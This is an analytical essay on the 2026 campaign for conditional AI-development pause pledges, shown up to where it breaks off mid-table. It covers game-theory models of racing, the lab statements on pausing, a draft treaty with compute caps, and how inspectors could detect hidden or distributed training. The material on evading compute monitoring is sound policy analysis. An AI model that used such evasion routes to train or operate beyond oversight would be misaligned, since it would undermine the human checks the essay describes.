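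The plan has obvious weaknesses, many of which the proposer admits. Any way of confirming a signer's work email address may risk the employer finding out. Signers who walked out could lose their jobs, and those on H-1B visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Researchers in China might face worse. One lab with too few signers would still block everyone, because the plan needs enough signers at every lab, though not unanimity within each. The plan may also be losing force. If computing power and automated research matter more to progress than researchers do, a walkout slows progress less, and the proposer concedes that researchers may not be able to have a major impact for much longer.

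### "Racing to Ruin"

In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study the problem of stopping with more realistic assumptions. In their model, two firms develop a technology at the same steady speed, and each can stop but never restart. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The risk of a disaster depends on how far the leader has gone, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The risk comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so firms that have stopped can keep earning from what they have already built. Apart from being permanent, stopping in this model is very close to the pause that the marchers want.

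A firm whose rival has stopped keeps going as long as the percentage growth in its profits from pushing its technology a little further is larger than the chance of disaster over the same short time. In symbols, this condition is ∂log π/∂*t* > λ, where π is the firm's profit, *t* its own level of technology and λ the risk.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that if the firms can see each other perfectly, the frontier always ends up at least as far as a monopolist would take it, and no further than a firm would take it if it kept wrongly assuming that its rival was just about to stop. The gap between careful and competitive behaviour can be large. In one example, two firms split a prize evenly whatever they do, and under the paper's illustrative values, both stop after about 1.0 units of time. If the split depends moderately on who is ahead, the upper limit rises to about 3.5.

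The upper limit exists because the danger is by then so great that a firm would rather stop than race alone. Neither firm needs a promise, because either can stop first, knowing that the other will see it and want to follow. In the two-lab example above, by contrast, racing alone scored 4, and a lab that stopped first would have lost. Fudenberg and Koh describe the change as one from a problem of competition to one of coordination. If the labs are already past the upper limit, the marchers are asking for something in the labs' own interest, but otherwise each lab still has a reason to cheat.

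Fudenberg and Koh next show that the result weakens if a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. If the average delay is too long, it becomes an equilibrium for both firms to race until disaster, meaning that neither gains by changing course alone. Better outcomes are still possible but not guaranteed. In one illustration the critical average delay is 15 units of time. Doubling the risk in their formula raises it to 35, because more danger makes cooperation easier. If the delay is short enough, both firms always stop eventually, though each would prefer to stop second. They overshoot the limit by an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

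They then add distrust by supposing that each firm thinks its rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, the firms can either both stop at once or both race to disaster. When trust is high, the chance that two rational firms race forever is small, and it falls with the square of the odds that a firm is rational.

Faster news can make cooperation harder. A firm that would hear quickly about its rival's stop is tempted to keep racing until the news comes, rather than stop on the agreed day. In one illustration, each firm gives its rival only about an 8% chance of being rational. The two can still agree to stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive. If the delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3, the agreement fails because each firm prefers to wait and see. Below about 0.6, cooperation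 becomes possible again because the news is fast enough for one firm to risk stopping first. The 8% is so low because disaster comes quickly in this illustration, which makes endless racing nearly worthless, so it shouldn't be taken as an estimate of how little trust real labs need.

Under the ordinary reading of the pledge, a chief executive would also be waiting to see the other side stop. If every lab promises to stop when it sees that the others have, they have all adopted the strategy that undoes a joint stop in the model. This is a strong argument for the self-ratifying wording or a fixed date. In the cases Fudenberg and Koh focus on, stopping together at a known time takes less trust than stopping first.

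In issue 468 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Anthropic's Jack Clark concludes from the paper that a slowdown needs companies to share information about their development, and tools for checking what they share. He sums this up as "trust, but verify". That is right for a lab deciding whether to stop first, but the model suggests that labs trying to stop together should agree on the timing as well as the checks.

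We can't tell from the mathematics which situation the real labs are in. The two firms in the model are identical and agree about how dangerous the technology is, whereas the heads of real labs disagree. A lab head who thought the risk was small would carry on after seeing a rival stop. Fudenberg and Koh note that their argument for the upper limit extends to more than two firms, but only because each firm can see every other firm stop.

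### Could it be easier than it looks?

In *An easy coordination problem?*, Katja Grace (2026) questions whether coordination is a deep problem at all. She points out that four of the people supposedly trapped in the race are Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei, who all say that AI poses a huge risk. She adds that they are rich, powerful and clever, and that one of them was on a world champion team at Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances. If the four talked and decided they wanted to pause together, she asks, would they really fail to do it, to win over the other people they needed, or to work out how to check on one another?

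She treats China the same way. Its leader is one of the people who would have to agree, and she lists possible obstacles. Perhaps none of the executives has his phone number, or he won't speak to them, or he is beyond reason, or they have nothing he wants. None of these sounds impossible to overcome. She doesn't feel that the executives are "bringing their A game".

Grace's argument is mostly a series of questions, and it is more convincing about some obstacles than others. It works well against the problem of who stops first, because four people who can telephone each other can agree on a date to stop, and game theory gives no reason why they shouldn't. It also shifts the burden of proof to executives who call coordination impossible, who ought to be able to say what they tried and where it failed.

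It works less well on whether they want to stop. Each of the four may prefer a joint pause to a joint race but still prefer winning to either, as the labs do in the two-lab example. A shared dislike of where the race is heading is not enough either. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that, in its model, firms race above a critical market size even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. The model also gives the campaign some support, because devices that let firms commit themselves can improve outcomes in some environments. A pledge would be such a device if breaking it would hurt the firm.

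### Should the labs be asking governments instead?

Mikhail Samin raised a more practical objection during the London hunger strike in September 2025. Trazzi had defended his request as reasonable given what Hassabis had already said in public, and thought DeepMind might agree to it. Samin replied that the other major companies were vanishingly unlikely to all agree to stop unless the US government told them to. Samin thought a statement from Hassabis would help show where DeepMind stood, but the commitment itself would have no effect because its condition would never be met. He suggested asking the companies to ask the US government to stop everyone instead, perhaps on condition that China stopped everyone there.

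Another participant in the discussion thought this made the demand clever. They argued that DeepMind would lose nothing by accepting, since the other companies wouldn't agree, and that the campaign would get a lot of publicity.

That reply implies that a promise is weak evidence that a lab would really stop, since the lab gives up nothing by promising if everyone expects the condition to fail. A refusal would be more informative. A lab that won't sign even then must think that it might one day have to keep the promise, or else see a legal or commercial disadvantage in signing.

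Samin is right about the starting problem. A government can set the date, name the labs, inspect them and punish a hold-out, none of which a conditional pledge does. Many people inside the labs seem to agree. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. But when Trazzi announced another march in mid-September, he wrote that Amodei and Altman had both called for government intervention and that the US government had not yet responded.

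The two requests also support each other. A government can more easily impose a pause if the companies have already said on what terms they would accept one, and a company that has published its terms can't so easily lobby against them later. The sensible response to Samin is probably to ask for both. The July demand is only for the pledge, which keeps it simple but leaves out government, the actor most able to bring about the condition.

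### What would end the pause?

Before the March protest, SFist noted that the organisers hadn't been explicit about what they wanted a pause to accomplish. Jungpil Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore, made the same complaint about Anthropic's proposal in June, asking "a pause toward what, exactly?" in *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*. He wants to know what research on controlling AI must achieve before development resumes, how well people must understand a model's inner workings, and which institutions must exist first. Anthropic had acknowledged that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides, but Hahn says it answered none of these questions, and that without such answers a pause is "merely a deferral".

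Deferral is worth more than Hahn allows if the danger comes from going further. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms gain by stopping even if they never start again, because they avoid additional risk and keep their profits. But the model leaves out the possibility that further development might become safe, which is why most people want an exit. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) add this possibility in a second model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. A safety threshold rises steadily, and firms are in danger only when the leading technology gets ahead of it, so they can pace themselves instead of stopping. When the stakes are low, firms only race. At intermediate stakes, either racing or pacing can last, and at high stakes, only pacing does. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can temporarily hide what their newest systems can do.

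A chief executive could model the end of a pledge on other proposals. The six-month pause in the 2023 letter was easy to check, but its length had no connection to whether anything had become safer, and a lab could spend the time preparing a bigger training run for the day after. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that all participating frontier developers stop certain work whenever one of them discovers sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Analysing those capabilities would be one of the conditions for resuming, which ties the end of the pause to the reason for it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an international halt that lasts until development can go ahead without catastrophic risk. This is the right goal, but people who disagree about the risk today would probably also disagree about when it had gone.

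The conditional pledge lapses if another lab starts training again. Because that is the only exit, a lab that has grown tired of the pause has an incentive to accuse another of cheating, since it cannot otherwise leave honourably. The coalition would have trouble agreeing on a better exit, because its members' goals range from a first step towards a treaty to a permanent ban.

A minimum term, like the *K* months in the researchers' proposal, would avoid most of that argument. For example, the labs could promise to stop for a year and to use the first six months to agree on a test for resuming and who would apply it. If they failed to agree, they would have to decide in public whether to renew the pause or go back to racing.

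## What had the three companies already said about pausing?

Before July 11, all three companies had said that slowing down might be wise, but none had promised to do it on the campaign's terms. Anthropic had once gone further than the marchers asked by promising to pause regardless of what its rivals did, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026.

### Google DeepMind

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate pausing the development of bigger models, to give regulation and society time to catch up, if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to pause. This was almost exactly the campaign's condition. Hassabis replied, "I think so," and added that it had always been his dream for developers to collaborate "in a scientific way" as AGI came near. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of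 AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange from Robert Wright's newsletter.

Four months earlier, Trazzi had fasted outside Hassabis's office, seeking a public answer to much the same question. Hassabis's reply to Chang could generously be read as that answer, but she had asked only whether he would advocate a pause, not whether DeepMind would join one. She had also made the other companies' willingness a premise of her question, so he didn't have to explain how he would know that they had stopped.

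The collaboration he described isn't really a pause either. The blog post's full title calls it "A CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund together. Researchers at such a laboratory would presumably keep training more capable models, but jointly and more carefully. After the march, Hassabis talked more directly about a coordinated slowdown, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*.

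Dario Amodei shared a session with Hassabis at Davos, where he predicted that AI would help cure cancer but also spoke of "immense and grave risks", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that both men had suggested around that time that no AI company could slow down on its own without help from regulators. In *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*, Hashim took this as a cry for help and thought the timing was awful. He wrote that only governments working together could restrain the companies, and that any agreement that relied on trusting the United States seemed unachievable.

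The marchers' demand is about what a company would do if the others stopped, whether or not a government had made them stop. A chief executive could therefore make a promise even if only governments can slow the race.

### The pause Anthropic promised in 2023

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on September 19, 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever it became able to build them before it could put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and set safeguards for each level. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it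 showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive on its own.

To know when to stop, Anthropic planned to test a model every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as extra training compute. It aimed to set the tests to trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute it considered dangerous. After a model passed, its effective compute could then grow fourfold before the next test and stay below the dangerous level. If a test triggered and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training until they were.

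Anthropic even promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which its partners would keep the models they already had. The marchers wanted this kind of pause, except that Anthropic's was unilateral. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. It allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, and even then it would consult governments first. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which it wrote after the British government had recommended such policies, Anthropic called the pause perhaps the most notable aspect of its own policy.

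Under the promise, a company that got its safeguards ready in time would never have to stop. Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards in May 2025 and later said the cost had been reasonable.

By then Anthropic had also softened the promise. The March 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed it to pausing training until the required security was in place. But a new footnote allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer was passing a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk. Anthropic had rejected that kind of reasoning in 2023. If it did lower its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

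### What changed in February 2026

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the unilateral commitment. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it would try to advance the industry-wide measures but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its main reason was the prisoner's dilemma, and it also feared that a careful developer that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

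In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) described some practical difficulties. It often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Politicians had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. The research institute RAND had judged that protection against top-priority operations by the most capable attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

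The RAND point is the most serious. If no company can build the safeguards alone, the old promise could have required Anthropic to halt indefinitely while everyone else continued. One executive told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But a promise to pause is only useful if the company keeps it when that is difficult. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, TheZvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now give no weight to any lab's safety promises.

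The retreat also affected more than one company. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes such frameworks as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause unilaterally because its rivals might not stop. That reasoning supports the campaign's case for a conditional pledge, since the objection would not apply if the rivals also stopped. But because Anthropic has already withdrawn one promise to pause, it will find it harder to convince its rivals that it would keep another.

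Anthropic retained some promises that depend on competitors in an appendix. They concern "highly capable" models, defined in the February version as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

- If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
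- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match their standard and delay until it does.
- If one competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up but won't necessarily delay.

If every other major lab stopped training tomorrow, none of them would soon have a highly capable model, so the first promise would apply if Anthropic was about to build one. This is a real commitment, which uses "we will" where the June essay uses "we expect", and it would take effect in nearly the circumstances the marchers describe. But Anthropic could keep training until it was close to building such a model, and resume once it had a safety argument it found convincing.

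Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times before the march. On April 2, twelve days after the first San Francisco march, it added that it might pause even where the appendix didn't require it. Anthropic called this mostly a clarification, and nothing in its changelog connects the change to the protest. The July 8 version, in force during the march, says the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, which is not a commitment to pause.

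On one reading, the July revision also made the threshold for a highly capable model harder to reach. Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress steady. The company admitted that it had found the threshold difficult to define.

### "When AI builds itself"

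On June 4, five weeks before the march, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, published *When AI builds itself*. They write that recursive self-improvement isn't inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. They had access to the company's internal data, and much of the essay is about how far Claude has taken over the work of building Claude.

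By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark say this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. When the company polled 130 research staff in March, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. Favaro and Clark think the true figure was somewhat lower, and cite research by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, showing that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

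Claude had also become very good at experiments with a fixed goal. In one recurring test, Anthropic gives a model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. In a more open-ended project, the company studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best the strong model could do. A team of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

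An AI system that builds its own successor would also have to decide what is worth trying, and the evidence that models can do this is weaker. Favaro and Clark describe a test built on 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Given the work up to that point, Anthropic's best model of November 2025 suggested a better next step than the researcher's 51% of the time, and by April 2026 the figure was 64%. But at 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Another copy of Claude judged the comparisons.

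All this is good evidence that AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, but much weaker evidence that it could soon direct that work. Favaro and Clark more or less agree. They think AI will most likely do most of the development while people still set the direction and judge the results. They also consider full recursive self-improvement plausible, though it is the scenario they feel least able to predict. They reply to sceptics that Claude doesn't need good judgement to make a large difference, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

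They then write that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. Trazzi objected to the word "expect" in the sentence that follows, but that sentence is hedged in other ways too. It opens with "If such systems existed", meaning systems that let developers verify that others around the world have really stopped and that nobody is secretly using the slowdown to get ahead. The marchers' condition, that other developers at or near the frontier do the same, comes after that. Nobody had built such systems by June, so the expectation didn't yet apply. Anthropic also expects to "slow down or temporarily pause", so it could meet the expectation by only slowing down while everyone else paused.

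Favaro and Clark also considered a unilateral pause. They write that one lab could do it immediately, but that it would accomplish much less, because it would change who was in front without starting the wider deliberation they want. Anthropic had been committed to such a pause less than four months earlier.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that the company was urging an industry-wide pause, but it had asked only for the option of one in the essay. ControlAI was therefore right that Anthropic had not called for a pause. Clark described the essay's purpose modestly in an interview for Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). He said that the best approach had always been to "socialize the concept" and give people a sense of what was coming.

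Nolan also pointed out that Anthropic, which investors valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to sell shares to the public. This made people understandably suspicious, since a claim that Claude may soon build its own successor could help attract investors. The passage on pausing is harder to explain that way, because shareholders have little reason to like a company that talks about halting its main line of work. But Anthropic risks little by talking about a pause while the conditions for one are so far from being met. The share sale is a reason to check the internal figures carefully, though several of them come with caveats that a pure sales pitch would have left out.

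### OpenAI

OpenAI made its promise long before the others, in its 2018 charter. The company worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

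This is an explicit commitment, and unlike the conditional pledge it doesn't require every other lab to act. But it doesn't promise a pause. OpenAI would help a rival finish, so AGI would still arrive, perhaps sooner. OpenAI also decides which rivals count as safety-conscious. If it had invoked the clause in favour of Anthropic in the summer of 2026, OpenAI would have stopped competing, but the marchers would still have had a reason to protest because Anthropic would have continued with OpenAI's help.

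It's unclear whether the clause still matters much. OpenAI's earlier post *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited it as one of the arrangements that tied the company's incentives to a good outcome. When OpenAI later restructured, critics worried that the clause would lapse, but the *November update* from the campaign Not For Private Gain concluded that it had survived along with the rest of the charter. In *Our principles*, published on April 26, 2026, Altman set out five principles to guide OpenAI's work and left out the clause. He promised to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles change, but did not explain the omission. OpenAI again named the five principles as its guide in its public policy agenda of June 3.

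OpenAI has never taken the charter down, so the clause probably still formally applies, though I doubt anyone at a rival lab was counting on it.

One sentence in Altman's principles comes close to describing a pause. He expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI developers to solve serious safety or social problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is stronger than Anthropic's June statement in one way, because Altman doesn't make it depend on rivals stopping or on anyone being able to check that they have. But it's weaker in most other ways, because he doesn't say which problems would be serious enough, who would decide that OpenAI had solved them, or whether all training would stop in the meantime.

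OpenAI had raised the idea of a general slowdown in *AI progress and recommendations*, published on November 6, 2025. It called the risks of superintelligent systems potentially catastrophic and said safety research could inform global decisions, such as "whether the whole field should slow development" as recursive self-improvement came closer. It also wanted the frontier labs to agree on shared safety principles and on ways to reduce the pressure to race, but it left open whether to slow down. Its firmest statement was that obviously nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them. The marchers wanted a limit on training models, which this limit on deployment did not cover.

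By June 2026 the company's leaders were somewhat more definite. Four days after Anthropic's essay, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that there should ultimately be an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI efforts. One of its goals should be to make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety and alignment can keep pace.

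Their reason was that the incentives of commercial and national competition are "hard to escape". This is close to Samin's argument that companies won't stop unless a government makes them. But the organisation did not exist, and Altman and Pachocki gave no date beyond "ultimately" and didn't say what OpenAI would do in the meantime. The passage therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI sincerely wanted an enforceable slowdown or hoped to avoid one.

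The rest of the post, however, favors automating AI research. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* found the proposal awkward beside OpenAI's own goals, the first of which is to build an automated AI researcher. Altman and Pachocki thought AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. Their answer to the apparent contradiction was that alignment is a hard research problem and people will need AI systems to help them solve it quickly. On that view, pausing too early would take away the best tool for making AI safe. The marchers see automated research as the thing most likely to get out of control. A promise from Altman would not settle this disagreement, though evidence on whether AI systems can do trustworthy alignment research would help.

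OpenAI announced on the same day that it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, though it said the sale might be a while off, according to *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Is Entering Its Third Phase, Shares Plan* (2026). Anyone who dismisses Anthropic's essay because of its share sale would have the same reason to dismiss this post.

### How far each fell short

Anthropic was closest to meeting the marchers' demand. Amodei would have met most of it by signing the sentence from the June essay himself, with "commit" in place of "expect" and without the words "slow down or". The remaining difficulty would have been the lack of any means of verification. Hassabis had responded favourably to a condition close to the one the marchers wanted, but he had said only what he would advocate and would still have had to promise that DeepMind would act on it. Altman was furthest from meeting the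 demand. He had never publicly agreed that OpenAI would stop if the others did, and he preferred to leave the decision to an organisation that somebody else had yet to create.

The table applies a shorter version of the earlier checklist to each statement, in order of date.

| Statement | Who speaks | Condition | Expects or commits? | Verification | Main shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
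| OpenAI, charter, 2018 | The company | A safety-conscious rival is close to AGI | Commits | None; OpenAI judges | Helps the rival finish instead of pausing |
| Anthropic, first scaling policy, September 2023 | The company | Its own safeguards aren't ready | Commits | Its own tests | Withdrawn in February 2026 |
| OpenAI, recommendations, November 2025 | The company | Recursive self-improvement is getting closer | Neither; raises the question | None | Takes no position on slowing down |
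| Hassabis at Davos, January 2026 | Chief executive | All other big AI companies are willing | Neither; "I think so" | None in the question | Would advocate a pause; no promise to join |
| Amodei around the time of Davos, January 2026 | Chief executive | Regulators help | Neither | None | Says why one company can't slow down alone |
| Anthropic, third scaling policy, February 2026 | The company | It has a clear lead with a highly capable model | Commits to delay | Mostly its own judgement | Ends once it has a safety argument |
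| Altman, principles, April 2026 | Chief executive | Serious problems remain unsolved | Expects | None | No trigger, and no clear halt to training |
| Anthropic, June 4, 2026 | Favaro and Clark, for the company | Verification exists, and others near the frontier slow or stop | Expects | Required, but not yet built | Not a promise, and not from Amodei |
| Altman and Pachocki, June 8, 2026 | Chief executive and chief scientist | An international body finds it necessary | Neither; says what should exist | Left to the future body | No undertaking by OpenAI itself |

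## What would a pause stop, and could anyone check it?

Stop the AI Race describes a pause in which the labs start no new training runs for larger or more general models. They would move staff to narrow applications or to alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Customers would keep the models they already use.

This covers the obvious case, where a lab has filled a new data centre with chips to train its next flagship model. But labs can also make an existing model more capable without making it larger, for example by training it further with rewards for writing programs that work. Labs could still make a lot of progress if the pause allowed this, but if it forbade all further training, a lab couldn't correct a dangerous fault in a model that millions of people were using.

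A lab can also often get better answers from a model without changing it, by letting it work on a problem for longer or by running many copies and keeping the best result. Engineers call running a trained model "inference". It involves no training, so the organisers' description seems to allow it however much computing it uses.

AI-assisted research is the hardest case. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code, and the organisers' terms would not stop the company from using Claude during a pause to develop better training methods and having a much stronger successor ready to train on the day the pause ended.

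### The draft agreement

The organisers cite a far more detailed proposal for an international halt, written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets it out as a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The researchers present their numbers as best guesses for negotiators to revise.

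It starts with caps on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, a one followed by 24 zeros. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to submit its training code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Below 10²², anyone could train freely. Further training of an existing model would have its own cap of 10²³, because many such models circulate openly and nobody can recall them.

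These caps are so low that the developer of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, could not legally train it again, because training it took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The coalition could make exceptions for safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles, which fits the organisers' idea of moving staff to narrow applications.

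The draft therefore covers further training but puts no cap on inference. In August 2025 its drafters thought existing models didn't seem obviously capable enough that running them would bring superintelligence much closer. They warned that once a model could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which would take more invasive checks. Anthropic's figures from June 2026 cast doubt on their 2025 assumption. A treaty signed now would probably need rules on inference, which nobody has worked out in as much detail as the rules on training.

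The draft would also require anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s to keep their chips in a declared facility. The H100 is a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each country would have 120 days to gather these clusters and submit a register of their locations and contents, which it would update at least every 90 days. Owners would keep their property, and large data centres could stay where they were.

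Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards. This is feasible because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. A factory would have to stop producing AI chips if inspectors couldn't track its output.

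Inside the declared sites, inspectors could install cameras, measure power and network traffic, and repeat some of the work the operator said its chips had done. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

A country could also request a challenge inspection of a suspected site. The host would have to grant access within 24 hours, but no country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. Each one would need the consensus of an executive council whose founding members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own sites. That is an odd weakness in a plan written for parties that don't trust each other, although a veto would look like an admission of guilt and both countries would continue to gather their own intelligence.

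The draft treaty also restricts research, including work on better general training methods, training across scattered sites and more efficient AI chips. Governments would forbid some of this research to everyone, including academics, and would interview researchers and monitor where they were employed. The march's organisers only want the labs to give their researchers other work for a while.

### What a cap would catch

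A rough calculation shows how a large training run compares with these caps. Take 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. In practice chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40% of that speed, and that the run lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The total is

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

That is about 300 times the draft's cap. The cluster would reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, in about four minutes and 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours.

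Other proposals would treat the same run differently. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for international agreements, four of which set numerical limits. One bans training above 10²⁵ FLOP, so it would also stop this run. Two set the ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, and under those the run's total compute would require only a licence. But one of the two also limits clusters to 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, and this cluster could run ten times as fast.

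A lower cap covers more models but is harder to enforce. The table shows how long Scher and colleagues calculate that clusters of different sizes would take to reach their two main thresholds. They assume that each chip works about two and a half times as fast as in the example above, mostly because it uses less precise arithmetic. The last column shows how long the 3 × 10²⁶ run would take at the same speed per chip.

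| Size of cluster, in H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | under 3 hours | 5 weeks |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | 1 year |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 10 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 4 months | about a century |
| 16 | 1 week | 2 years | about 600 years |

A secret cluster of 1,000 chips could break the treaty's 10²⁴ cap in under two weeks but would take a decade to match the large run. The labs would therefore have to find sites of that size to enforce the cap, but they could ignore them for some time if they only wanted to be sure that nobody was training a much bigger model.

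### How a cap wears out

*The Closing Window* (2026) says a cap on training compute depends on two conditions, neither of them permanent: advanced models must still need large, monitored clusters, and any model people can train below the cap must remain harmless.

Better algorithms undermine the second. Researchers have historically cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take only 10²² in a little over four years, and the owner of 16 H100s could train it in a week without anyone's permission. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut computation by about as much as two years of typical progress.

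The true rate may be much faster. In December 2025 MIRI published an analysis suggesting that "catch-up" progress, which reduces the compute needed to reproduce abilities that some model already has, might be 60-fold a year. The same hundredfold saving would then take less than 14 months. On the slow estimate, a cap would last for years with occasional adjustment, but on the fast one it would be out of date before inspections were fully under way.

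The coalition could keep lowering the cap, but it would have to find smaller and smaller clusters, until consumer computers became a concern. This is why the draft restricts research. A pause by the leading labs might also slow algorithmic progress if they really reassigned their staff, although academics and smaller companies would continue their research.

The first condition fails if developers can spread one training run over many small sites. Normally the chips exchange so much data that they have to be in one building or close together. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites start-ups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) on computers on different continents. It is unclear whether these methods can keep up with frontier training. The most sceptical view in that review is that, within a decade, inspectors could lose the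 ability to detect frontier training runs by physical means.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the group's own definition of a cluster left a gap here, so it added a limit on memory. MIRI expects that a secret network would involve so many sites and technicians that somebody would give it away. That is plausible for a frontier model in 2026, which needs a vast number of chips, but it becomes less plausible each time better algorithms reduce that number.

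### Finding the chips

A lab can safely keep a conditional pledge only if it believes it would probably catch a rival cheating. That requires both finding the chips and working out what they are doing, and some of the available methods are much more ready than others.

| Method | What it can show | How ready it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
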